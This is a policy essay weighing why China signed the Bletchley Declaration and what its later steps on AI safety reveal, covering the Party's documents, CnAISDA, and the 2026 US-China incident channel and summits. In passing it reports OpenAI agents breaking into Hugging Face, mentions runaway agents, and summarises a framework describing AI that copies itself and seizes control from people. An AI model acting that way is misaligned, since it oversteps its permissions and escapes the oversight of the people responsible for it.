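Matt Sheehan has made the fullest case, though a cautious one, that the concern was real. He traces the idea of human control from respected scientists such as Andrew Yao to a ministry's expert committee in 2021, Xi's initiative in 2023 and the Party's call for AI oversight in 2024. He told Colville in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024) that two years earlier people in China had discussed AI safety mainly in private. He thought the Party's own use of the term had since moved closer to what Western scientists mean by it.

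The argument is weakest in connecting the advisers' views to the leaders'. When Colville asked what the leadership understood about AI, Sheehan said "we don't really know". He would not have been surprised if Yao had briefed people at the level of the Politburo, but he had not seen Yao's name in any of its study sessions. Some of his best evidence also dates from after the Bletchley summit. The Party's call for oversight came eight months later, so it can show that concern was growing, but not that it was strong enough in November 2023 to affect the decision to sign.

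Alex Colville later objected, in an article for the China Media Project, that Chinese and Western officials mean different things by safety. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 also contributed to the regulator's standard, which puts political content first, so he infers that the standard is probably a fair guide to what safety means in the pledge. He adds that one Western list of catastrophic AI risks includes authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion, so he thinks other people should fear part of what Beijing calls safety.

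Sheehan had already given a partial answer in the interview. He treated banned content as a compliance matter for the internet regulator, but thought the newer policy documents and the scientists' dialogues concerned machines escaping human control and other very large disasters. A government can have both concerns, and a party that puts its own rule first has an obvious reason to fear a machine that nobody can control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. Colville has good evidence that China and the West define safety differently, but it is much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders do not fear a catastrophe.

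A sincere fear also does not require goodwill towards America. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects each government to reduce the risks because it believes its own national security depends on doing so, "regardless of what the other does". His argument therefore applies even if China is a selfish rival.

### A cheap signature with several uses

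Sheehan also gave a tactical reason for signing. He wrote in 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried that other countries would cut China out of international governance. The Declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and signing it ensured that Beijing "didn't lose its seat at the proverbial table". Sheehan left open whether China had acted from real concern or was only manoeuvring.

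Bill Drexel suggested that the signatures on the October 2023 paper that Yao wrote with Bengio and Hinton might also have been a way to gain time. He told Henshall that Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, so he suspected that the scientists had cleared their plans with officials beforehand. Approval might mean that the officials were worried too. It might also mean that they saw some advantage in joining the discussion, such as more time for China's own AI development.

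Signing would not obviously have bought China time, since Chinese laboratories could keep working whether or not anyone signed. Talks might have delayed further American restrictions, but new chip rules came out two weeks before the summit. Drexel also raised the possibility that if China's leaders decided the export controls made it impossible to keep pace, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. That strategy makes sense for a country that is behind, but Wu Zhaohui did not ask for such rules in the reported parts of his speech at Bletchley. The closest China came to it in 2023 was Zhang Jun's request at the Security Council that leading companies avoid risky technologies.

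The best evidence that China's acceptance was tactical comes from the year after the summit, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first governmental dialogue on AI. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls on chips lifted. That request proves little by itself, since a government terrified of AI might still think the controls unfair and raise them at every meeting. The choice of delegates is stronger evidence, because the Chinese team was better prepared to discuss the controls than the danger.

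Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated laboratory, has since built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic found its results similar to his company's. Singer concludes that the recognition of such risks "is no longer one-sided". But the laboratory's testers did not negotiate in Geneva, so their work does not show that the negotiators have changed their minds.

Singer and Sheehan both reject trading looser American chip controls for Chinese promises of more safety. Sheehan argues that making advanced AI safe is a difficult, changing problem, and that a government that works on it only as a concession will do it badly. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in chips.

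Drexel doubted that China would cooperate on AI, given its record on climate change, space debris and biological risks, while Robert Trager pointed to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a sign that rivals can cooperate. They disagree less about China's sincerity than about whether it matters. In Trager's example, each superpower only had to prefer a world in which fewer countries had the bomb, without trusting the other or caring about humanity. Chinese leaders have a similar reason to cooperate if they think a runaway AI would hurt China whoever built it, and tactical motives might then be enough. But if they think the danger is remote, they have every reason to trade their cooperation for something else, as Drexel fears. Horsfall defended inviting China in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, while admitting that Liz Truss "may well be" right that Beijing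 would not keep its word.

### Recognition as the prize

Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko developed the standing explanation long before the AI summits. *Status Seekers* (2010) argues that since the Cold War China and Russia have shaped their foreign policies around recovering great-power status. It uses social identity theory, which comes from psychology and holds that people want their groups to be distinctive and well regarded. A country that feels it ranks too low can copy the leading countries, compete with them directly or look for a different way to excel. *Quest for Status* calls these strategies emulation, competition and creativity.

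China's behaviour over two decades is an example. In the 1990s the Clinton administration made entry to prestigious clubs such as the World Trade Organization conditional on progress towards democracy and free markets. Larson and Shevchenko write in *Prestige Matters* that a frustrated China tried competing for prestige, but its missile tests in the Taiwan Strait only frightened its neighbours. It then turned to methods that did not challenge America, such as hosting six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The talks made China indispensable on a problem Washington cared about, and President George W. Bush showed his appreciation with formal summits and a regular high-level dialogue.

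Bletchley fits this pattern fairly well. China gained a place among the main AI powers by attending, and it had put forward its own principles two weeks earlier. Sheehan told Colville that since the chatbot rules of 2023, China's top leaders had come to see AI governance as a matter of "national power, and geopolitical positioning", not just of managing public opinion. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, he noticed how much the organisers wanted foreigners to see China as open, responsible and, in some areas, ahead.

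However, a government seeking recognition at Bletchley would presumably have advertised its signature, and Xinhua's report on the Chinese delegation did not mention the Declaration. Larson and Shevchenko's work could explain the omission, since they argue that China wants recognition for its distinctive identity, not for fitting into Western institutions. Xinhua did publicise the delegation's promotion of Xi's initiative, which fits that argument. Their account is plausible, but it makes the status explanation hard to refute, because publicity for Xi's initiative and silence about a British text both count as status seeking.

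In September 2026 Sam Altman appealed to status directly, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety. Both governments rejected a slowdown anyway, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. This is a poor test of the theory, because Altman could not award the prize and Xi could have won it only by accepting an American company's idea. The manner of the request mattered as well as its content. Larson and Shevchenko had warned in 2010 that China was more likely to revalue its currency out of self-interest than to comply with humiliating demands from Congress.

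### How diplomats change

All three explanations assume that Chinese officials had already decided their position before they arrived at Bletchley. Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, studied how contact with foreign officials had changed Chinese diplomats in arms control talks between 1980 and 2000. He asked why a rising power would accept limits on itself that did not increase its relative strength. Ambrosetti (2010), in a French review also titled *Social States*, describes the three processes Johnston found and reports that his findings draw on more than 120 interviews.

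One process is mimicking, in which a newcomer who does not yet know the rules copies the others out of caution. When China joined the Conference on Disarmament around 1980, its foreign ministry began building a group of arms control specialists like those in other governments. The specialists learned to submit technical papers instead of making political speeches.

Officials acting under social influence go along with the group to win approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they believe. Johnston's main example is the nuclear test ban. The ban would hurt China's army, which wanted to finish its testing programme. But non-Western governments had condemned Chinese tests between 1993 and 1996, and Chinese diplomats looked for a compromise that would protect the country's image as a responsible great power.

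Persuasion goes deeper because it changes what the official believes. Johnston thinks this happened in the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments discuss Asia-Pacific security. Chinese officials there came to accept that countries in the region could cooperate on security instead of each looking after itself.

If Chinese leaders were sincere about AI, either somebody had persuaded them or they had reached the same conclusion on their own. Social influence is closest to a wish for standing. Mimicking, or copying what other states do, matches none of the usual explanations of why China signed at Bletchley, and analysts may have neglected it. In November 2023 hardly any government had a settled view of frontier AI. A ministry without one could have signed because 27 other countries were signing, with no tactical plan.

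As Foot emphasises in another review of the book, people can behave as a group expects without changing what they believe. Cooperation alone is therefore not enough to show persuasion. Ambrosetti is not sure that Johnston showed persuasion even for the ASEAN forum, since Chinese leaders might have valued the forum as a counterweight to American pressure. He also doubts that reputation and material power are as separate as Johnston makes them, because officials can use a good reputation to obtain resources. If he is right, tactics and the pursuit of standing are also hard to tell apart.

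Johnston also discusses cases in which disapproval did not sway China, including its refusal to sign the 1997 treaty banning landmines. The Seoul summit may be another, since China did not sign a ministers' statement that nearly every other country from Bletchley signed. If China had joined the Bletchley Declaration mainly to avoid standing apart, it would probably have signed in Seoul too, unless it thought few people would notice its absence.

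### When an act reveals a belief

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) explains how leaders can make other governments believe them. A costly signal is an act that a state would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said, because it is expensive or hard to reverse. Fearon distinguishes two kinds of signal. A leader can tie his hands, for example with a public threat that would embarrass him at home if he backed down, or he can sink costs by spending up front, as when he mobilises troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, though he found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes seem to.

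The Bletchley Declaration was hardly a costly signal in either sense. China spent nothing on it. Xi faces no election, and the text had no deadlines or measurable promises, so even a well-informed Chinese citizen would have struggled to show that he had broken it. In a policy brief on costly signals in AI, CSET defines tying hands more broadly, to include public commitments before a foreign audience. By that definition, the signature was a costly signal, but a weak one.

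The CSET brief also gives examples of costlier acts. A government takes on costs it can't recover when it builds AI testing facilities or requires developers to register their algorithms. It takes on future costs when it agrees to long-term verification or to accounting for the chips in its data centres. With other acts, such as investing in models whose workings people can understand, it can recover some of its initial spending over time.

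But an expensive act can still reveal nothing. Suppose an act costs a government *c* and brings it side benefits worth *s*, such as prestige or tighter political control, whether or not AI is dangerous. A government that believes in the danger gets an extra benefit *b*, because it thinks the act makes a catastrophe less likely. The unconvinced government will act if *s* is greater than *c*, and the convinced one if *s + b* is greater than *c*. The act distinguishes them only when

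*s < c < s + b*.

With made-up values of 2 for *s* and 5 for *b*, both governments would sign a declaration that imposes almost no burden. Only the convinced one would adopt a measure with a burden of 4. Neither would adopt one with a burden of 8, so refusing a very burdensome measure does not prove disbelief.

China's 2023 chatbot rules cost companies money, but regulators wanted to control political content anyway, so the rules are weak evidence that anyone feared a catastrophe. Even a modest measure would be stronger evidence if it had no political or commercial use and officials did not advertise it abroad.

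A government that thinks its country is behind will also see more harm in delaying AI development for the sake of caution. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how leaders see China's technology and economy compared with others'. China did little in 2023 to restrain its most advanced models, but because it was behind, this is weak evidence that its leaders did not believe the warnings.

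### What to look for

The table lists what we would expect of China's later behaviour under each explanation. The last column shows whether that behaviour would help us choose between the explanations.

| What China might do | If sincere | If tactical | If seeking standing | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a general warning that binds nobody | Likely | Likely | Likely | **No** |
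| Sign a detailed safety plan drafted mainly by others | Likely, if it accepts the terms | Only for something in return | Only if others treat it as a co-author | Partly |
| Regulate political content in chatbots | Likely | Likely | Likely | **No** |
| Pay for tests or limits against loss of control, without publicity | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Refuse a slowdown tied to American chip controls | Likely | Likely | Likely | **No** |
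| Respond to a slowdown on equal terms, with no chips on offer | Negotiate about the danger | Agree only if it helps China catch up | Agree if it shares the credit | Partly |
| Complain or found its own body when others exclude it | Possible | Likely | Likely | **No** |
| Share safety findings with those who excluded it | Likely, if secrecy allows | Only for something in return | Likely, if it gets public credit | Partly |

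Much of the behaviour that commentators cite falls in the rows marked "No". One example is China's rejection of Dario Amodei's plan in September 2026. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it treats AI as a "core sovereignty capability". A government that feared AI could have rejected the plan because it would leave China weaker, a tactical one because it had nothing to gain, and one that cared about status because it resented the terms.

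The refusal therefore does not contradict the security minister's warnings of the same month. A column in Jewish World Review argues that the difficulty is now to persuade Chinese officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back, rather than to convince China that the risks are serious. That fairly describes what Chinese officials said in public. It is unclear whether they would have made any concessions for a plan without chip controls, because Amodei did not offer one.

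China's reaction to exclusion is also weak evidence that it wanted standing. Larson and Shevchenko predicted that if democracies formed a club without China and Russia, the two would stop cooperating or act as spoilers. China did build its own organisation after Britain left it out of the testing agreement. But a government acting tactically would want allies too, and China kept attending the summits, including the one in Seoul, where the hosts left it out of the leaders' session.

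Sheehan instead suggests testing how well Chinese officials understand the danger. He writes that American officials cannot just believe a counterpart who claims to take a risk "very seriously", but that they can often tell from a long conversation whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards, because such knowledge is hard to fake. The Geneva talks seem to have gone badly by that measure, but Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing in May 2026 led to an agreement to set up a new governmental dialogue. Sheehan admits that a government may understand a risk and still not act on it.

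### Why there may be several answers

China did not decide to go to Bletchley as a single person would. Johnston's book, as Foot points out, is about individuals and groups rather than a unified state. During the test ban negotiations, the diplomats cared about China's reputation while the army cared about its weapons, so they would have given different reasons for signing.

Chinese officials are similarly divided over AI policy. Sheehan told Colville that officials concerned with the economy had pushed back against the internet regulator's draft chatbot rules in 2023, arguing in effect that "we cannot sacrifice our AI industry entirely" for the sake of censorship. Several offices probably had a say in accepting the Declaration too, so China may not have had a single motive. The science ministry may have agreed with the scientists, the foreign ministry may have wanted China to have a seat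 at the talks, and officials responsible for industry may have seen nothing in the text that would hurt Chinese companies.

The comparison with a parliament has limits, because no member of a parliament has as much power as Xi Jinping has in China. If he had strong views about AI risk, they would count for more than everyone else's combined. But no public evidence shows what he thought in 2023 about the risk of human extinction from AI.

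The same official could also have been frightened of AI, hoped for cheaper chips and enjoyed sitting near the American commerce secretary. Together, these reasons might have led him to recommend signing even if none would have been enough alone.

Signing a declaration can also have effects that the signatories did not intend. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars now usually treat commitment and signalling as separate ways in which institutions influence states. The Bletchley Declaration was a poor signal of what China believed, but it could still shape what Chinese officials did afterwards. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, for instance, became senior advisers to the scientific report that Bengio led. China's arms control specialists gained influence in a similar way. As arms control negotiations became faster and more technical, the government needed people who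 could follow them, and those people then had an interest in China's continued participation.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) shows the reach and possible limits of such effects. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still records that China was the second country to sign, after the host, the United States. Yet neither country has ratified the treaty, and it has never entered into force. Kimball argues in *Revitalizing Diplomatic Efforts to Advance CTBT Entry into Force* that the treaty has nevertheless established a global norm against nuclear tests, but that governments must keep renewing that norm for it to last.

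## What has China done since that bears on whether it meant what it signed?

China's conduct in the three years since it signed the Bletchley Declaration is better evidence of whether it meant what it signed than the signature itself, especially where China gave something up. The declaration forbade nothing, so checking China's sincerity is harder than it was with the nuclear test ban, when one could look at whether China kept testing.

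China has taken steps on AI safety since signing, but it has seldom given up much to do so. Its leaders now talk about losing control of AI in stronger terms than they did in 2023, advisers close to the government have founded a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, and China and the United States have agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. The table ranks the main steps roughly by how much China has given up for them so far, starting with the least.

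| What China did | Main concern | Whom it binds | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Xi and other leaders, 2025–2026 | Loss of control, among much else | Nobody | Almost none |
| Statement with the United States on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Catastrophic risk | Two governments, without inspections | Almost none |
| Founding of CnAISDA, February 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Nobody | Low |
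| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk and content control | Nobody directly | Low |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Probably large-scale dangers | Officials, who have until 2029 | Low |
| Incident channel with the United States, September 2026 | Runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups | Two governments, on unclear terms | Low until somebody uses it |
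| Zhipu's safety commitments, May 2024 | Catastrophic risk | One company, voluntarily | Potentially high for the company, nothing for the state |
| Chatbot rules, July 2023 | Mostly political content | Companies, by law | Substantial |

### What Xi and the Party said

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". According to the excerpts in MIRI's memo, he also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. His 2023 initiative had presented human control as a rule for people to follow, but by 2026 he was treating loss of control as something to prepare for, since a government needs an emergency response only if it thinks prevention might fail.

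Xi has more authority than anyone else in China, but he gave the speech at the conference where China had just launched WAICO, to an audience that included many foreign guests. A leader who only wanted China to look responsible could have given the same speech. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also had a foreign audience in January 2025, when he warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

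MIRI presents such remarks as signs that China wants to coordinate on AI. Of the twelve entries in its memo, seven are official statements or texts that the government agreed to, four record what individual scholars said or signed, and one concerns CnAISDA. None describes a limit that China placed on a Chinese laboratory.

MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for willing partners. It quotes Zhang Jun's 2023 warning about a "runaway wild horse", but not his promise in the same speech to keep putting development first. It also makes small mistakes, such as dating CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months too late.

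The Party decision of July 2024 is better evidence than any of the speeches, because the leaders wrote it mainly for Chinese officials. It came out of the Third Plenum, where the Central Committee set out its economic and social programme for the next five years. One of the decision's goals was a system to supervise and regulate the *anquan* of AI. Singer and colleagues call this the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety yet at that time.

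The clause appears among measures on public safety, so Sheehan is probably right that the leaders had large-scale dangers in mind, though they did not specify which ones. The *People's Daily* article that called for "frontier safety technology" is weaker evidence of the leaders' views than it looks, because an official in Jiangsu Province wrote it, not a central leader.

The decision binds officials, who have until 2029 to carry out its reforms, but places no duty on companies. Two years later Xi was still calling for laws and warning systems, which suggests he thought much of the work remained.

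### Frameworks, laws and one company's promise

In September 2025, a standards committee under the internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The first edition, published a year earlier, had already warned that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also described a future in which AI systems copy themselves, gather resources and try to take control from people.

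This counts against the view that official talk of AI *anquan* is mostly about censorship. The regulator that polices political content had now overseen a text containing some of the main fears in Bengio and Hinton's paper, and a wish to censor chatbots doesn't explain a worry about machines that copy themselves. The Framework also covers harmful content, so Colville's point that the Party mixes the two concerns still stands.

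The Framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore. Binding law has moved more slowly. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks and supervision of AI safety, but it gives frontier model developers no specific duties. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that the international work of China's safety experts had not yet led to substantial domestic policy, particularly on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models.

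Zhipu AI made a more demanding promise than any the government has made. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The signers promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, before the Paris summit, to publish their plans for staying below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

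Those terms might one day require a Chinese company to stop building something. But the commitments were voluntary, and Zhipu missed the Paris deadline for publishing its plan. Several signers from other countries also missed it, so the lapse does not show that Chinese promises are less reliable than others. The commitments also reveal little about Beijing, which was not a party to them. Officials evidently tolerated Zhipu's signature, as they had the scientists' signatures in 2023.

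### An institute that does no testing

CnAISDA first appeared in public in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit, where its representatives described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. The British and American institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice carry out a cyberattack. According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA did no such testing when they studied it and had no power over developers. It mainly represented China in talks with foreign counterparts, and it also advised the government.

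CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Some members run their own tests on models, checking for output that would harm China's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of the tests sometimes unclear. The most surprising member is a research centre that mainly serves industry and coordinates bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It may be there to provide administrative support, or to make sure someone in the network speaks for development.

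The network gave China a safety institute without requiring the government to create an agency, impose tests on companies or choose one institution over its rivals. The government also kept some distance from the network. CnAISDA's leaders have claimed credibly that the government supports them, but the exact relationship is unclear.

All of this fits a government that wanted a representative to send to meetings, which is roughly what Singer and colleagues conclude. CnAISDA's focus on the catastrophic risks that motivated the first institutes fits less well, because other governments were losing interest in those risks by early 2025. France and India had announced institutes in January without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. If Beijing had only wanted to fit in, it could have copied them.

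The most likely reason is that its founders chose the subject. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi had all signed warnings about such risks, and they built the body they had wanted for some time. The choice is good evidence of their convictions but weaker evidence of the government's, because the government mainly just let them go ahead.

### Did the 2023 warnings change anything in China?

Singer and colleagues think the warnings had a real effect, and they describe how. Some Chinese experts had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s, but the subject had little place in policy. In 2023 Chinese scientists signed warnings alongside famous Western scientists, and then the government agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. This made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy, though it came second to economic growth.

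Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley, which also gave the worried experts a model to copy. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, comments by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute prompted several Chinese panellists to say they would welcome a Chinese institute. After the Third Plenum the following month, groups in Beijing and Shanghai seem to have competed for the role, and some put up websites claiming to represent the Chinese institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a national network. The name was almost the same as the Chinese name CnAISDA used when it appeared five months later.

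The account is based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. It is plausible, but any interviewees who helped build CnAISDA had reason to think their own efforts mattered. There are also at least three other explanations of why AI safety rose in China.

The release of ChatGPT came before all the warnings and could have alarmed scientists in both China and the West. Chinese technical research on AI safety grew noticeably around 2023. It included surveys of alignment methods and SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers help with weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Researchers who had used GPT-4 could have started worrying without an open letter. If ChatGPT caused both the Western warnings and the Chinese concern, the two would have risen together even if neither had affected the other. But the Chinese government first responded to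 ChatGPT with rules on content and then with a push for growth, so ChatGPT alone does not easily explain why China ended up with a body devoted to AI catastrophe.

Chinese advisers may also have raised the subject without foreign help. The 2021 norms from Xue Lan's committee already included the demand for human control, and in 2019 Fu Ying had led work on principles that included keeping AI *anquan* and controllable. The warnings therefore can't have introduced these ideas to Beijing, but they may have made people listen to advisers who already held them.

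The last explanation is fear of exclusion. Ten jurisdictions had safety institutes by the time of the Paris summit, and Britain had left China out of its testing agreement. Singer and colleagues hold a similar view of the government's motive. This explanation is largely compatible with their account of the warnings, since the institutes that China risked being left out of came from Bletchley. Bletchley may therefore have changed Chinese policy by making officials worry about missing meetings, without making them more afraid of AI.

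Without the British and American institutes, China would almost certainly not have built a counterpart to them. The effect on the Third Plenum's clause is harder to judge, because the leaders had several reasons to want oversight of AI by 2024 and did not say which one prompted the clause.

### Talks with the United States

Two weeks after Bletchley, Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials from both sides met in Geneva in May 2024, but they issued no joint statement and did not meet again while Biden was in office.

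In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI that started a nuclear war would cause as great a catastrophe as any in the 2023 warnings. But both governments gave up little by agreeing, because neither army was likely to want a machine to make that decision and neither government could inspect the other's command systems. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul declaration on military AI, which dealt with the same subject. That declaration also covered many other military uses, so Chinese officials may have objected to something else in it. They may also have seen more prestige in a joint statement with the American president than in joining dozens of other governments.

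The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that little further cooperation followed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two governments agreed to launch a new dialogue on AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the new effort to manage mutual vulnerabilities one of the summit's profound but less noticed achievements. The governments had also spent six months easing their trade conflict, so China had reasons other than the danger of AI to agree to talks.

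China may also have joined the talks to gather intelligence. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. Chinese officials could hope to learn the same things about America.

On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip controls and that Beijing had not yet accepted. Beijing agreed within the week. Chinese officials had treated chip controls as the main subject in Geneva, but they accepted this arrangement without any public concession on chips. That would be surprising if their interest in safety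 were purely tactical.

China may also have hoped that a concession on AI would win goodwill on tariffs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The same round covered tariff cuts and a trade council. But the setting doesn't prove that this was a Chinese tactic, since the Americans had also sent their treasury secretary.

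### What the incident channel would cost

The two governments announced the results after Xi's visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the State Council said it would be in November. Both texts also mention a channel for reporting incidents.

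Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent gave some idea in an interview, saying he wanted the two governments to agree on the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) ("Bessent says China and the US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"). He also blamed OpenAI's management for the recent case in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

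That case shows why the channel seemed to have little downside for China. The best-known runaway agents of 2026 were American, so at first China could expect to receive more embarrassing news than it sent. Even a government that did not believe in catastrophic risk would want early warning of American accidents. China would find the channel harder to use when a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system and Beijing had to tell Washington. If Chinese officials ever made such a call promptly, it would be stronger evidence that they took the danger seriously than anything they have signed.

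Some people in China wanted the channel to have firm rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue discuss in November?") is a post by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It suggests that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if either government failed to report one.

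The account cites people close to the Chinese negotiations, but only as saying that specific issues would be taken up in November because the September meeting had been short of time. The list of topics seems to be the account's own. Still, the post is in Chinese, and its writers discuss escaped models as a practical problem for governments, without mentioning extinction or treating the danger as an American invention.

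On 28 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with America would be enough to govern AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel but said China was also willing to keep talking to the Americans.

### The Shenzhen meeting

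In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said that Trump's November meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report on the speech, notes that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

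When the presidents met on 19 November, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together against the security risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control, according to the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Xi raised human control himself, whereas in October 2023 the foreign ministry had left it off its list of the main points in his initiative. The Chinese magazine Caixin put human control in the headline of its report on the meeting.

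The next day Bessent gave a more specific result, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered this one of the trip's major achievements. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

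Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement. Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a commitment, or Chinese officials may not have wanted to publicise a limit on their own army. Until Beijing confirms it, the agreement is poor evidence of what China has accepted.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. Neither Xinhua's account nor the report on Bessent's interview mentions a session. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China-US AI dialogue: what should they discuss next?") still described the next dialogue as due that month. Officials could have met quietly in Shenzhen or in the last days of November, or missed the date. A delay would not count against China in particular, since either government could have caused it.

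Abiri pointed out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, but he thought an idea that had become American policy stood in the way. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi could therefore ask for common rules with little risk that the Americans would agree to them.

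Three days before the presidents met, the US Department of Commerce tightened the chip controls again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. China had gone to Bletchley two weeks after a similar tightening. It did not stop talking about AI risk in protest either time, although in 2026 Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders and could hardly have turned one of them away.

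Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own. He had an interest in playing down the effect of the controls. But if he was right, American chips had become a less valuable reward for cooperating on safety, so the tactical explanation is weaker for 2026 than for 2024.

### Speed, open models and published tests

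In the same years Chinese leaders pushed for faster AI development. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released its open model R1 in January 2025 and shook stock markets around the world. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Singer and colleagues describe the leadership's wish to speed up AI as urgent and unmistakable, and doubt that its attention to safety has kept pace. In 2026 the government rejected the American calls for a slowdown.

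In 2023, fear of falling behind was a good explanation for such haste, even in a government that took the danger seriously. It becomes less convincing as the gap with America narrows, because Chinese laboratories get closer to building the systems their own scientists warned about. It will no longer work if China catches up and its leaders still put off costly safeguards.

Chinese support for open release is also hard to reconcile with a strong fear of catastrophe, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. China benefits from open models, so it would have lost a great deal by banning them completely. But the government could have required developers to test their strongest models for help with biological weapons before releasing them. China would have given up far less by doing this, and the tests would have done little for censorship or prestige, so whether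 the government required them is evidence of whether it believed the warnings.

Chinese companies have also published little about the safety of their models. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave both Chinese companies in its AI Safety Index, Zhipu and DeepSeek, a failing grade. The grades partly reflect how much a company discloses, and Chinese companies have less reason than American ones to publish voluntary policies because they already answer to a regulator. The best American company got only a C+.

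The record has improved somewhat since. Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks come from outside the companies, but one company, DeepSeek, published safety tests of its R1 model with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model for anyone to download.
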